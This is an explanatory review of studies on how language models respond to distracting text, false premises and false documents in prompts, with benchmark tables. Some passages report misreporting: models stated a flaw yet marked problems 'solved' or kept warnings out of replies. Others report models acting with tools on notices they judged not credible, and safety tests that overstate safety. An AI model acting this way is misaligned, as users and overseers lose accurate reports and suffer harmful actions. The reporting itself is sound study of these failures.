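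Using a clause that might matter can be reasonable. The philosopher Paul Grice described how people generally expect speakers to say what is relevant, and school problems usually meet that expectation. Suppose 19 of every 20 quantities in such problems are needed for the answer. Before taking the wording into account, the odds that the five small kiwis matter are then 19 to 1, so ignoring them is the better guess only if the wording favours irrelevance by more than 19 to 1.

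A careful model could give both answers, but the rerun, like the original test, scored only the last number in each response, so "190, or 185 without the small ones" would count as wrong.

Ambiguity doesn't explain every failure, though. In another of Mirzadeh and colleagues' problems, the task is to work out what Liam should pay for school supplies at current prices. The problem also includes the irrelevant fact that prices were 10% lower last year. The correct answer is $291, but o1-preview subtracted 10% and gave $261.90, which is what the supplies would have cost last year.

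The rerun's filter may also have removed difficult but fair problems along with the ambiguous ones, because a clause that misleads language models may look relevant to the language model checking it. Claude Opus 4.6 also checked the clauses, and the two models often disagreed, with one keeping 12% of them and the other 36%. The drop disappeared with either selection, but 117 problems are too few to rule out a loss of a few points.

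### Rewriting the question first

*GSM-Noise* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) altered school mathematics problems to resemble the questions real users ask, which can be badly formed or full of irrelevant details. These changes lowered the scores of open models such as Llama and Qwen, while closed models were more robust. In tests from early 2025, adding random punctuation marks to mathematics problems lowered the scores of seven open models with 1.5 to 8 billion weights, and adding more marks lowered them further.

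Zhang and colleagues have the model rewrite the question before solving it, leaving out irrelevant text and reorganising the rest. Prompting the model to do this improved results by 2–12%, fine-tuning it to do so by 4–13%, and reinforcement learning by 3–25%. The researchers describe the rewrite as lowering the question's entropy, or roughly its uncertainty.

Rewriting the question can't add missing facts, so it probably helps by separating the decision about what matters from the calculation that follows. But a mistake in the rewrite can carry through to the answer. If the rewritten kiwi problem lists 83 kiwis for Sunday, correct arithmetic will still give the wrong total, 185.

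Training on problems with irrelevant numbers can also help. *Cutting Through the Noise* reports that such numbers lowered scores by about 26% in relative terms, and that fine-tuning on similar problems improved performance on them by about 8%.

### Distracting documents

Models often receive whole documents or long conversations along with a question. Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, added three kinds of distracting text to 11 existing tests to make a benchmark called NoisyBench. The tests covered reasoning, questions about documents, the use of software tools, and alignment, which here included social bias. The distracting text was a random document, a random chat history, or a look-alike, which a language model wrote to resemble material for the question. These are the average scores:

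| Model | No distraction | Random document | Random chat | Look-alike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77.8 | 70.8 | 62.5 | 48.0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 72.4 | 54.1 | 59.4 | 47.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 72.0 | 61.1 | 54.9 | 50.2 |
| Qwen3 4B | 58.4 | 45.2 | 46.5 | 32.7 |
| R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 32.4 | 11.6 | 23.0 | 6.3 |

Lee and colleagues report a drop of "up to 80%", which is the fall from 32.4 to 6.3 in the last row. The averages are harmonic means:

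11 / (1/x₁ + 1/x₂ + … + 1/x₁₁)

A single score near zero pulls this kind of average down sharply. The last model scored 0.8 on one tool-use test with look-alikes, down from 10.2. With ordinary averages, its score falls from 48.5 to 26.8, a drop of 45%, and Gemini's drop shrinks from 38% to 29%. Both losses are still large but much smaller than the headline figure.

The damage also depended on the task. With look-alikes, Gemini's score fell from 84.0 to 33.0 on one test of questions about documents but only from 87.7 to 83.2 on competition mathematics. A mathematics problem contains everything needed to solve it, whereas a question about documents requires the model to choose the right source. Lee and colleagues removed distractors that helped with the answer. Some of the remaining distractors may have suggested a wrong answer, which would make them more like false documents than irrelevant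 text.

They also argue that random text alone can damage alignment, citing Gemini's fall from 94.0 to 60.5 on the test of social bias. But in their results, look-alikes caused that fall, and random documents lowered the score only to 90.0. Random chats did more damage on another alignment test, lowering Gemini's score from 84.4 to 53.7.

### Longer reasoning and attention

The more closely a distractor resembled the question, the longer the models' reasoning traces became and the less accurate their answers were. Longer distractors did not produce longer output, so the amount of text the models had to read does not explain the longer traces. Lee and colleagues conclude that additional reasoning often makes performance worse when there are distractors. But a confusing distractor could cause both the long trace and the wrong answer. To test whether longer reasoning itself reduces accuracy,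 researchers would have to vary its length while keeping the distractor fixed.

A further test measured attention, the weights that determine how much each earlier token affects what a model writes next. The researchers gave Qwen3 4B simple arithmetic questions that included irrelevant sentences, such as one about the probability that a cat weighs 325 grams. The model gave much more attention to those sentences when it answered wrongly than when it answered correctly. This is consistent with the model using the irrelevant text, but the result comes from one small model and doesn't show that attention caused the errors.

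Of the remedies Lee and colleagues tried, reinforcement learning worked best. They used an ordinary reward for right answers, then added a second reward when the model copied or paraphrased the useful information in its reasoning. These are the average scores with look-alikes:

| Method | Qwen3 4B | R1-Distill-Llama 8B | Qwen3 30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.6 | 6.3 | 41.6 |
| Prompting | 25.0 | 14.4 | 42.2 |
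| Fine-tuning | 16.7 | 14.7 | 27.5 |
| Reward for right answers | 31.5 | 23.4 | 42.3 |
| Both rewards | 33.4 | 25.6 | 44.4 |

Fine-tuning harmed both Qwen models, although it had helped in *GSM-Noise*. Lee and colleagues attribute this to forgetting, in which new training overwrites older abilities. The tests also differed. Zhang and colleagues trained models to rewrite school problems, while NoisyBench covers a much wider range of tasks. Tools such as a document search and a calculator raised models' scores when there were no distractors but lowered them when there were.

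### Consistency on easy questions

Even without distracting text, a model can answer one version of a question correctly and fail another. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 recent models on 136 groups of four similar questions that are easy for people, such as counting the mugs without steam in a picture. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. When a model had to be right on four tries at each of the four versions, the average fell to 86%.

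The researchers estimated this from six tries per question. If c of the six were right, the chance that four tries drawn from the six are all right is C(c, 4) / C(6, 4), where C(n, 4) is the number of ways to choose four items from n. One failure in six therefore lowers a question's score from 1 to 5/15, or one third. The score for a group is the product of its four question scores.

Much of the fall from 97% to 86% comes from requiring every try to succeed. If each of the 16 tries had an independent 3% chance of failure, all would succeed only 0.97¹⁶ ≈ 61% of the time. If a model instead always passed or always failed a given version, it would pass all four versions 0.97⁴ ≈ 89% of the time. The measured 86% is much closer to 89%, so the best models mostly fail the same versions repeatedly. GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, was right on 97.8% of single tries and on all four tries 97.5% of the time.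 A slightly different question might therefore reveal a mistake that repeating the same question rarely would.

Different models also tended to fail the same version. In one group of spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version, and that version accounted for 78 of the group's 89 failures. Versions that look equally easy to a person can evidently be harder or easier for models, which is another reason to be cautious about the changed numbers in *GSM-Symbolic*.

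In about 8% of the wrong answers on the exam, the model either accepted a false claim or solved the familiar version of a puzzle after a key detail had changed. The second mistake is the kind of pattern matching that Mirzadeh and colleagues described, so current models still make it. About 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading images. The exam doesn't measure sensitivity to errors in prompts, because it doesn't compare clean questions with damaged copies. The researchers also kept only questions that at least one model in their trial panel had failed, so the failure rate on everyday questions is probably lower.

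These results matter for experiments that add noise to a question, because a model can fail a new version of a question even without noise. Comparing one clean question with one noisy copy may therefore overstate the harm caused by the noise. Testing several clean versions as well would show how much the answers vary without noise.

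## Questions that rest on a false premise

In the kiwi problem, every stated fact was true, and the model only had to ignore one of them. Other questions contain a false or impossible premise, or leave out a fact that the answer depends on. Correct reasoning doesn't guarantee a true answer to these questions, because a logically valid argument can start from a false premise.

### Four ways to respond

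Suppose a traveller writes that the Great Sphinx is east of the Nile and asks which bank to stay on to be near it. The Sphinx is actually west of the river, and a model can respond in four ways:

| Response | Reply |
|---|---|
| Reject the premise | The Sphinx is not east of the Nile. |
| Correct it and answer | The Sphinx is west of the Nile, so stay on the west bank. |
| Reason conditionally | If the Sphinx were east of the Nile, the east bank would be closer. |
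| Answer as if it were true | Stay on the east bank. |

Correcting the premise is the most useful response here, because the traveller's aim is clear and only one fact needs changing. Rejecting the question is better when the model can't tell which of several statements is wrong, or when no question remains after the correction. For example, a question about Einstein's age when he won his second Nobel Prize has no answer, because he won only one. If a necessary fact is missing, the model can ask for it or state what it is assuming.

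A model should follow a hypothetical, such as the earlier one in which cakes bake at 450°F. *Unraveling Misinformation Propagation in LLM Reasoning* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a base-8 number system, in which 7 + 1 = 10. Even the fourth response is fine in such cases, because the user knows that the premise is only supposed. Outside hypotheticals, that response can do harm, because it contains a false conclusion and no sign of where the conclusion came from.

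### Impossible engineering problems

Yang and Wang (2026), in *Language Models Can Notice an Impossible Engineering Problem*, tested 14 models on 30 pairs of mechanics problems. Each pair has a sound version and a flawed one, in which a single changed number or assumption makes the situation impossible. In one flawed problem, a beam carries a load that would make it collapse, and in another, a turbine disk spins faster than its bursting speed. Two independent solvers had to agree on every answer to one part in a million, and they showed that the flawed versions were physically impossible.

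The models had to end each reply with the status "solved" or "cannot solve", and the prompt did not warn them about flaws. A model rejected a problem if it chose "cannot solve" or left out a required answer. These are the results for eight of the models, out of 30 pairs:

| Model | Sound problems solved | Flawed problems rejected | Sound problems rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 30 | 30 | 0 |
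| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 28 | 28 | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 30 | 27 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 29 | 23 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 18 | 28 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 25 | 7 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 16 | 3 | 0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0 | 10 | 14 |

Ten of the 14 models had no false alarms (last column), including the three that rejected 23 to 28 flawed problems. But with only 30 sound problems, a model with no false alarms could still have a true false-alarm rate of up to about 11%.

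The 10 rejections by gpt-oss-120b don't show that it noticed a third of the flaws, because it rejected even more of the sound problems, and the only reason it gave was that the calculation was too hard to do by hand. A model that can solve a problem also won't necessarily reject the flawed version. Opus 4.8 solved more sound problems than GPT-5.5 but rejected a quarter as many flawed ones.

### Stating the flaw and reporting a solution

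Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5 together failed to reject 12 flawed problems, although the model stated the flaw in its reply each time. In 11 cases, it then solved a corrected version and reported the original as "solved". In the twelfth, it used the impossible load in its calculation anyway. Yang and Wang used other language models to classify these replies and had no human expert check the labels, but they also compared the numbers in the replies with the solutions of the corrected problems.

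Eight of the 11 cases involved a beam resting on a bed that can push it up but can't hold it down. In one of them, the loads lift the beam's left end by 3.49 mm. The sound version includes a gauge reading that agrees with this, while the reading in the flawed version shows the same end 2.84 mm lower than before. GPT-6 Astra pointed out the contradiction and chose "cannot solve". Fable 5.1 also pointed it out but set the reading aside and solved the rest of the problem. Sonnet 5 took the reading as proof that the end had stayed down, and the small model Haiku 4.5 based its answer on the reading without checking it.

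Fable's reply corrects the premise and then answers, as the best response to the traveller did. An engineer would see the correction by reading the whole reply, but a program that read only the status would miss it. In five of the 11 cases, the model mentioned the correction only in its prose, not in the structured part of the answer. The correction might also be the wrong one, because on a real site the gauge could be right and one of the stated loads wrong, and the model has no way to tell.

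Recent models did worse on 20 pairs of simpler problems, each on a single topic. Sonnet 5.5 rejected 15 of the flawed versions, Fable 5.1 rejected 14 and Opus 5 only 8. GPT-6 Astra, which had rejected every flawed problem in the harder set, missed four. In more than half of their misses on the simpler problems, the seven best solvers neither checked for the flaw nor mentioned it. They did at least one of these in every miss on the harder problems. This may be because solving the harder problems requires calculating the quantity that exposes the flaw, such as the collapse load. But the two sets also contained different kinds of flaw, so difficulty may not be the cause.

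### Changing the answer format

"Cannot solve" is an awkward label for a model that has just solved a corrected version. Yang and Wang therefore replaced it with "flawed" and asked for the type of defect and a one-sentence reason. They did not tell the models to check for flaws. Four models received both formats over the same period:

| Model | Flawed problems rejected, old format | Flawed problems rejected, new format | Sound problems solved, old format | Sound problems solved, new format |
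|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 12 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 28 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 27 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 29 of 30 | 25 of 30 |
| Opus 4.8 | 9 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 24 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0 of 16 | 15 of 16 | 11 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

In the first test, Opus 5 stated every flaw it failed to reject, so the new format may mainly have changed how it reported the flaws it found. That can't fully explain the results for Opus 4.8, which didn't mention most of the flaws it failed to reject. The new format lists possible defects, such as contradictory data, so it probably also prompted Opus 4.8 to look for them.

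Three of the models solved fewer sound problems in the new format, and Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 each rejected two sound problems. The number of pairs in which a model solved the sound version and rejected the flawed one rose from 12 to 30 for Opus 5 and from 8 to 19 for Opus 4.8, but fell from 26 to 25 for Sonnet 5.5.

Opus 5's score of 12 in the old format is also puzzling, because it had rejected 23, 26 and 29 flawed problems in three earlier runs with the same prompt. Either Anthropic had changed the version it was serving within a few days, or the model's behaviour varies more than those runs showed. It still solved nearly all the sound problems, so a test of ordinary accuracy would not have shown the change.

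### Claims that the user takes for granted

The engineering problems state their false premises as plain data. People often express a false belief more forcefully, and Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, tested whether that forcefulness affects the models' answers. They asked the models about roughly 13,000 claims on health, science and general knowledge, each at five levels of presupposition. Another language model judged whether each response agreed with the claim, disagreed or stayed neutral. For a false claim, only disagreement counted as accurate.

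The table gives a shortened example of each level and the average accuracy of six models on false claims, with their reasoning turned off (or to a minimum) and on:

| Level | Example | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, neutral | Is the Sphinx east of the Nile? | 77% | 81% |
| 1, mild | I have heard that it is. Can you tell me more? | 67% | 73% |
| 2, unequivocal | This is widely accepted. What else supports it? | 65% | 70% |
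| 3, writing request | Credible sources say so. Could you help me write an article confirming it? | 51% | 62% |
| 4, writing demand | Compile a report confirming it. | 43% | 53% |

Sathyanathan and colleagues report that reasoning raised overall accuracy by 2 to 11 percentage points. That figure includes true claims, on which reasoning made some models less accurate. For false claims, the average gain was about 4 points at level 0 and 11 at level 4, so reasoning helped most where the models did worst. Even with reasoning on, the models failed to challenge between 37% and 70% of false claims at level 4.

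The presupposition does not explain all of these failures, because the same models failed on 15% to 21% of false claims when the question was neutral. The stronger wording made them more likely to agree with a claim whether or not it was true. Between level 0 and level 4, the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning fell from 84% to 59% on false claims but rose from 80% to 91% on true ones.

The kind of request changes along with the strength of the belief. At levels 3 and 4, the user asks for writing that supports the claim, perhaps for a debate or a work of fiction. A model that writes it may be following the request without treating the claim as true. Levels 0 to 2 are all questions, so the fall from 81% to 70% across them is cleaner evidence that presupposition itself does harm.

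To see how the failures arose, the researchers read the responses and reasoning traces from 240 cases in which GPT-OSS 20B or Qwen3 32B had supported a false claim. The models expressed uncertainty in 57% of the traces. In most of those traces, they made small factual errors while gathering support for the claim, and later steps built on the errors until the conclusion looked coherent. In 43% of the failures, the models selected favourable evidence, left out contrary evidence or misrepresented facts. In about 12%, they invented evidence, almost always at levels 3 and 4, where the user had asked for an article or report.

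These figures describe only failures, so they don't show that uncertainty in a trace predicts a wrong answer. A model may express uncertainty just as often before it rejects a false claim. Still, the models often used the extra steps to argue for the claim instead of testing it, which suggests why reasoning helped so little.

### Wrong equations for a sound question

Feng and colleagues put the error in the user's suggested method. They supplied 400 mathematics questions with equations in which a language model had changed a number, an operator or the order of the terms. The questions themselves were sound, so the model being tested could still reach the right answer by correcting or ignoring the equations.

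For each model, accuracy covers only questions that it had already solved without the equations. GPT-4o mini scored 98.03% when it answered these questions again, because its answers vary a little from run to run. Wrong equations lowered this to 85.64%. The researchers then tried telling the model to correct any errors, fine-tuning it on 1,054 solutions that correct the equations in their first step, and doing both:

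| Method | Original questions | With wrong equations | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.03% | 85.64% | – |
| Instruction | 96.13% | 88.21% | 21% |
| Fine-tuning | 95.31% | 95.11% | 76% |
| Both | 95.71% | 95.68% | 81% |

All three methods cost 2 to 3 points on the original questions.

The instruction changed what GPT-4o mini wrote much more than it changed the final answers. The share of responses in which the model tried to correct the equations rose from 9.25% to 94.25%, while accuracy rose by less than 3 points. Without the instruction, the model usually reached the right answer but didn't mention the errors, so a user might go on using the wrong equation.

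GPT-4o mini was the least affected of the eight models. Mixtral 8×7B fell from 76.92% to 26.38%, and Llama 3.2 1B from 71.73% to 40.74%. The instruction lowered the Llama model's score further, to 26.80%, because the model often introduced new errors when it tried to make corrections.

Early corrections worked best. When the researchers wrote the first step of the solution themselves and replaced each wrong equation with the right one, the score of Llama 3.2 11B rose from 38% to about 77%. The same correction helped less when it came later, probably because the model had already used the wrong equations. Because the researchers supplied the right equations, this result doesn't show how much the model would gain from noticing the error early by itself. The fine-tuned GPT-4o mini is better evidence because it had to find the corrections itself. About a fifth of its corrections were still wrong,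 even when it also had the instruction.

The models had some reason to use the supplied equations, since the prompt introduced them as equations "that can be used to solve the problem" and its worked example contained correct ones. When told to follow the equations, as they should in a hypothetical, the models did so in only 37.75% of cases, slightly less often than without the instruction. These models could not reliably correct a false premise or reason from one on request.

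### Missing details in practical requests

Contradictions are much easier for models to notice than missing details. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PremiseSQL*, tested 16 models on 1,800 flawed questions about databases and the 1,800 sound questions from which they had made them. The models had to turn each question into a database query, or decline if it was flawed. The average results depended heavily on the prompt:

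| What the prompt says about errors | Flaws detected | Sound questions given a query | Sound questions judged valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 32% | 99% | not asked |
| The question may contain errors | 67% | 90% | 83% |
| The question contains a flaw | 93% | 52% | 32% |

The last and strongest prompt gives a false premise whenever the question is sound. Most models accepted it, so their high detection rate partly reflects obedience to the prompt. In practice, it would also produce many false warnings. If 50 of every 1,000 questions were flawed (an invented figure), this prompt would, at these rates, flag about 47 flawed questions and 645 sound ones, so only 7% of its warnings would be right. The milder prompt would flag about 34 flawed questions and 165 sound ones, so 17% of its warnings would be right.

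With the milder prompt, the models detected 97% of contradictions within the question but only 24% of ambiguous questions and 19% of those with unclear intent. *RPCBench* (Chen, Wu and Chang, 2026) found a similar gap in requests for recommendations. Without a warning, the 11 models tested detected 51.5% of flaws on average. They noticed 77% of requests that relied on unavailable information, such as a request for a large-print book when the data did not include font sizes, but only 10% of requests that left out something needed to choose between the options. They wrongly flagged only 0.55% of sound requests.

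A model can guess a missing detail without encountering a contradiction. Lin and colleagues examined 8,000 failures and found that the models had added an unsupported assumption in 73% of them. For example, a question about the "person with id 5" doesn't specify which kind of person, and a model may choose actors without stating that choice.

Whether such a guess is a mistake depends on what the user can see. Someone who asks for a film and gets an unsuitable one can ask again, so these tests may count some harmless guesses as failures. But if a database query counts the wrong people, the result still looks like an ordinary number, and the user may have no reason to question it.

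## False documents supplied with the question

A false claim can also reach a model in a document, such as a web page that a search adds to the prompt or a report that the user pastes in. The document may contradict what the model learned in training, and no fixed rule determines which the model should follow. If a model finished training in 2024 and a news article names a minister who took office in 2026, the article is right and the model is out of date. But if a web page recommends a treatment that doctors abandoned long ago, what the model learned in training may be more accurate than the page.

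A false document in a prompt can mislead a model more directly than a distracting one, because it contains a false answer to the question. Unlike a false document in the training data, it does not change the model's stored knowledge.

### Right and wrong documents about health

*HealthContradict* (Zhang, Bornet and colleagues, 2025) measured both kinds of error. It used 81 yes-or-no health questions with expert-checked answers, and 920 pairs of real web pages. The two pages in each pair gave opposite answers. These are the accuracies of four models, including Meditron3, a version of Llama with further medical training.

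| Model | No document | Right document | Wrong document | Both, right one first | Both, wrong one first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 77.9% | 70.0% | 37.8% | 59.6% | 54.4% |
| Meditron3 8B | 82.4% | 91.1% | 60.8% | 79.6% | 79.8% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 80.2% | 95.5% | 42.3% | 83.3% | 78.8% |
| GPT-4o | 77.5% | 97.5% | 64.5% | 94.5% | 81.1% |

One question was whether cell phones can cause cancer. The expert answer is no. Without a document, Llama gave "no" a probability of 0.72. The wrong page changed its answer to "yes", with a probability of 0.87. The right page lowered the probability of "no" to 0.57, when it should have raised it. The pages averaged 2,347 words and Llama did best with short ones, so length may be part of the problem.

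Meditron3 still got 38.3% of the cases it had missed without a document wrong when it was given the right one. It got 31.9% of the cases it had originally answered correctly wrong when it was given the wrong document. Zhang and colleagues conclude that models are more likely to fail by relying too much on stored knowledge. But Meditron3 was right far more often than wrong without a document, so these rates correspond to about 62 cases where it failed to use the right document and 242 where it followed a wrong one.

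Documents improve accuracy overall only if enough of them are right. If a share q of them is right, Meditron3's expected accuracy with one document is 91.1q + 60.8(1 − q) percent. That exceeds its 82.4% without a document only if q is above 71%. For GPT-4o, the threshold is 39%.

The prompts told the models to answer from the document, so a model that followed a wrong page was also following its instructions.

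### Why earlier studies disagree

*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) contrasts two well-known results. Models kept their stored answers about 47% of the time in one study and followed the document about 96% of the time in the other.

In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) made false passages by swapping a name. A passage about the First World War stated that the United States declared war on Taiwan, and the model still answered "Germany". In *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT write each false passage from scratch.

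Jeripity Venkata attributes the gap to coherence, because the rest of a swapped passage still fits the original name. The best evidence comes from Xie and colleagues, who tested the same models with swapped passages and newly written ones. When they replaced "Washington D.C." with "London" in a sentence that also mentioned the Washington Monument, ChatGPT still named Washington as the capital. The models were much more likely to accept the newly written passages.

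But those passages were also more persuasive. One gave Néma as the capital of France, cited the French government's website, and mentioned a royal palace. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the effect of coherence from the effect of supporting evidence.

The models' training also differed. Longpre and colleagues fine-tuned theirs to answer questions, then tested them partly on the same questions. The models kept the original answer most often on questions they had seen in fine-tuning, and larger models did so more often than smaller ones. The rate varied widely around the single figure of 47%, reaching 20% for models trained on one set of questions and 75% for those trained on another.

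Even the measure can mislead. Both studies use the memorisation ratio:

M = kept / (kept + followed)

Here "kept" is the number of stored answers the model gives, and "followed" is the number it takes from the document. If a model keeps 20 of 100 stored answers, follows the document in 50 cases and gives a third answer in 30, M is 29% (20 of 70), although the model kept only 20% of its answers. Third answers were common in the 2021 study.

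Xie and colleagues also found that models returned to their stored answers when the prompt included a passage supporting those answers alongside the false passage. A model that follows a false document when it is the only one supplied may therefore not follow it when another document supports the model's stored answer.

### Documents of a single sentence

Jeripity Venkata divides such experiments into three "regimes" and proposes that a different factor matters most in each. The proposed factor is coherence when the model sees only a document, how well the model knows the fact when it has already given its own answer, and the instructions when they specify which source to use.

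Jeripity Venkata asked five models 450 factual questions, mostly about films and other creative works. The document supplied with each question was one sentence giving a wrong answer of the right type, such as another director's name. The table shows how often each model adopted that answer, with facts classed as famous or obscure by Wikipedia page views.

| Model | Document alone | After own answer, obscure facts | After own answer, famous facts | Told to use own knowledge |
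|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 95.3% | 71.7% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 94.6% | 71.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 94.5% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 64.4% | 43.4% | 70.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 84.6% | 53.8% | 50.6% |

In the first column, one bare sentence was usually enough, so a false document doesn't need to be fluent or well argued. But a bare sentence also has no leftover clues like the Washington Monument, so such clues could still explain the earlier resistance. Jeripity Venkata acknowledges that the experiment did not vary coherence, so the paper's explanation of the 47% and 96% remains untested.

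Accepting the document was sometimes reasonable. Without a document, the models answered only 40% to 62% of the questions correctly, so in many cases they would have been wrong anyway.

The lower rates in the middle columns may also be partly due to the wording of the prompts. GPT-5.5 adopted the false answer 98.2% of the time when a single message quoted its earlier answer, and 84.0% of the time when the earlier answer was a real turn in the conversation. Jeripity Venkata attributes the difference to the structure of the conversation, but only the version with the real turn began its last message with "New source disagrees", which may have lowered the rate by pointing out the conflict.

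Instructions had the largest effect. All five models followed the document when told to use nothing else. The last column shows the results when the prompt told them to use their own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors. Much of the apparent trust in a document may therefore be an assumption about which source the user wants the model to use.

### False documents on professional subjects

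A response that adopts a document's answer can still include a warning that the document looks wrong. Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing a Side Is Not Enough*, tested for such warnings in the responses of five recent models: GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Qwen3.6 27B and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

The researchers started with 150 multiple-choice questions in health, psychology and economics. For each question, a language model judged whether any wrong option could pass as a credible claim and, if so, chose the best one. This left 142 questions. The researchers then kept only the 86 that every model answered correctly in at least 80% of attempts when given no document.

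For each question, another model wrote a passage supporting the wrong option, without being told it was wrong. The passage was then rewritten in three styles: a short social-media post with reaction counts, an encyclopaedia-style article with references, and a formal research paper. The researchers made matching documents for the right answers as a control.

In one question, a man has a stab wound to the chest, swollen neck veins and no audible heart sounds. The right treatment is to drain the sac around the heart. The false documents recommend draining the space around the lungs instead, and the article gives a reason to disregard the patient's normal breath sounds, which are evidence against that treatment.

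In the multiple-choice test, each model read a false article, wrote a two-to-four-sentence justification, and chose an answer. Luo and colleagues also used two older sets of false passages. The models usually chose the document's answer on every set except FaithEval, whose claims are the most obviously false. They followed the new psychology articles most often and questioned them least. GPT-5.4 and Claude kept the right answer more often than the other three models.

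Only about a third of the justifications flagged the conflict. For every model, those that did were much more likely to come with the right answer. Luo and colleagues distinguish two kinds of failure:

- In silent adoption, the more common kind, the model follows the document without mentioning a conflict.
- In flagged adoption, it points out the conflict and follows the document anyway. This was most visible in Gemini and Qwen.

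A model may notice an error and still adopt it silently. Gemini, Qwen and DeepSeek flagged conflicts substantially more often in their reasoning traces than in their justifications, so some warnings never reached the user. Claude flagged more conflicts in its justifications than in its traces. The four-sentence limit may have kept some warnings out of the justifications, but whatever the reason, a user who sees only the reply misses them.

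### Using a false document in a task

Luo and colleagues then asked the models to use the documents in realistic work. Some tasks were low-stakes, such as helping with personal study notes on chest injuries, and others were high-stakes, such as updating an emergency department's treatment protocol. Another model judged whether each reply completed the task, flagged the false claim and corrected it.

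GPT-5.4 usually did the task and made corrections most often. Claude refused more often, especially when the document was formal, but flagged the conflict less often when it complied. The other models mostly complied in all three styles. Only Claude and GPT-5.4 complied less when the stakes were high, and the stakes had little effect on how often any model flagged the conflict.

The document's apparent plausibility made much more difference. The five models rated the articles from 0 (impossible) to 3 (already true). Nearly all replies flagged the conflict at the lowest rating, but only about 25% did at the highest, while compliance rose from about 80% to nearly 100%. Part of this relationship is expected because the same models provided the ratings, and a model that misses an error will probably also rate the document as plausible. The low flagging rate still matters because users most need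 help with the least obvious errors.

The controls also show that a flag does not prove an error, because models sometimes flagged conflicts in documents based on the right answer. In these cases, either the model was mistaken or the generated text contained other errors.

### Training models to rely on the prompt

Instruction tuning, which is fine-tuning a model to follow instructions, can make it more likely to accept a false document. Han, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Instruction-Tuning on LLM's Susceptibility to Misinformation*, compared four models before and after this training. They counted only questions that a model answered correctly without a document, then measured how often a false paragraph changed its answer to the false one. One paragraph argued that Virginia was the first US state, because English colonists founded Jamestown there in 1607. (The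 right answer is Delaware.)

The paragraph came either in the user's turn or in an earlier turn presented as the model's own. These are the results for one of the three sets of questions:

| Model | User's turn, before tuning | User's turn, after | Model's turn, before tuning | Model's turn, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 52.3% | 77.3% | 66.4% | 47.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.7% | 92.4% | 65.9% | 88.2% |
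| Mistral 7B | 54.6% | 84.3% | 62.4% | 82.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 68.6% | 84.6% | 78.7% | 86.0% |

Before tuning, all four models were more easily misled by text in their own turn than by text in the user's turn. After tuning, the reverse was true of three of them. But the prompt told the models to answer "based on the document", so some of this change may be because they had become better at following instructions.

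Following instructions more closely can also help a model avoid repeating false information from a document. When Han and colleagues told models to use their own knowledge if the document seemed wrong, GPT-4o's rate of false answers fell by 69% and GPT-4o mini's by 20%, while the rates of the four open models barely changed. An appendix defines these falls as relative changes. The main text gives them in percentage points, but GPT-4o's rate could not have fallen by 69 points because it averaged only about 44% to begin with.

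Longpre and colleagues treated ignoring the supplied document as a fault, and nearly eliminated it by training on passages in which the answer had been swapped for a different one. This training makes a model better at using its prompt, but the model would presumably also accept a false document.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Misleads*, found a similar trade-off with prompts whose examples all follow a false scientific or historical rule. Existing methods for improving in-context learning lowered the share of answers that fit reality by up to 15 points. Li and colleagues then trained models on a mixture of prompts in which the rule applied and prompts that presented it as, for instance, someone's private theory. This raised the share of answers that fit reality by an average of 9.2 points over the original models and improved ordinary in-context learning. Models can therefore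 learn when to follow a prompt, at least if its wording hints at whether they should.

### Acting on a message the model distrusts

Luo and colleagues sometimes saw a model rate a document as fully plausible but raise a conflict when asked to use it. In *Beyond Belief*, Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026) found the reverse on a large scale. They wrote 196 false notices that asked for a password, a payment or a change of plan, and paired each with a legitimate notice. Five models first rated a notice's credibility from 1 to 7. A user then asked them to act on the notice with simulated tools, such as a payment system or a calendar.

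| Model | Acted on false notices, no rating | Acted on false notices, rating first | Acted when rating was 3 or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98% | 75% | 63% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 91% | 83% | 73% |
| Qwen3 14B | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 97% | 72% | 67% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 48% | 29% | 27% |

Asking for a rating reduced harmful actions by an average of 15 points. A safety test that asks for one may therefore make models look safer than they are in ordinary use.

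Not all of these actions were careless, since the models could not check whether a meeting had really moved and the user had asked them to act. Gemini refused every false request for a password or payment, and all its failures involved notices of changes to schedules, places or procedures. It gave those notices an average rating of 1.7 but acted on 48% of them. Kanaan and colleagues did not record whether a model warned the user while acting, so some of these actions may have come with a warning.

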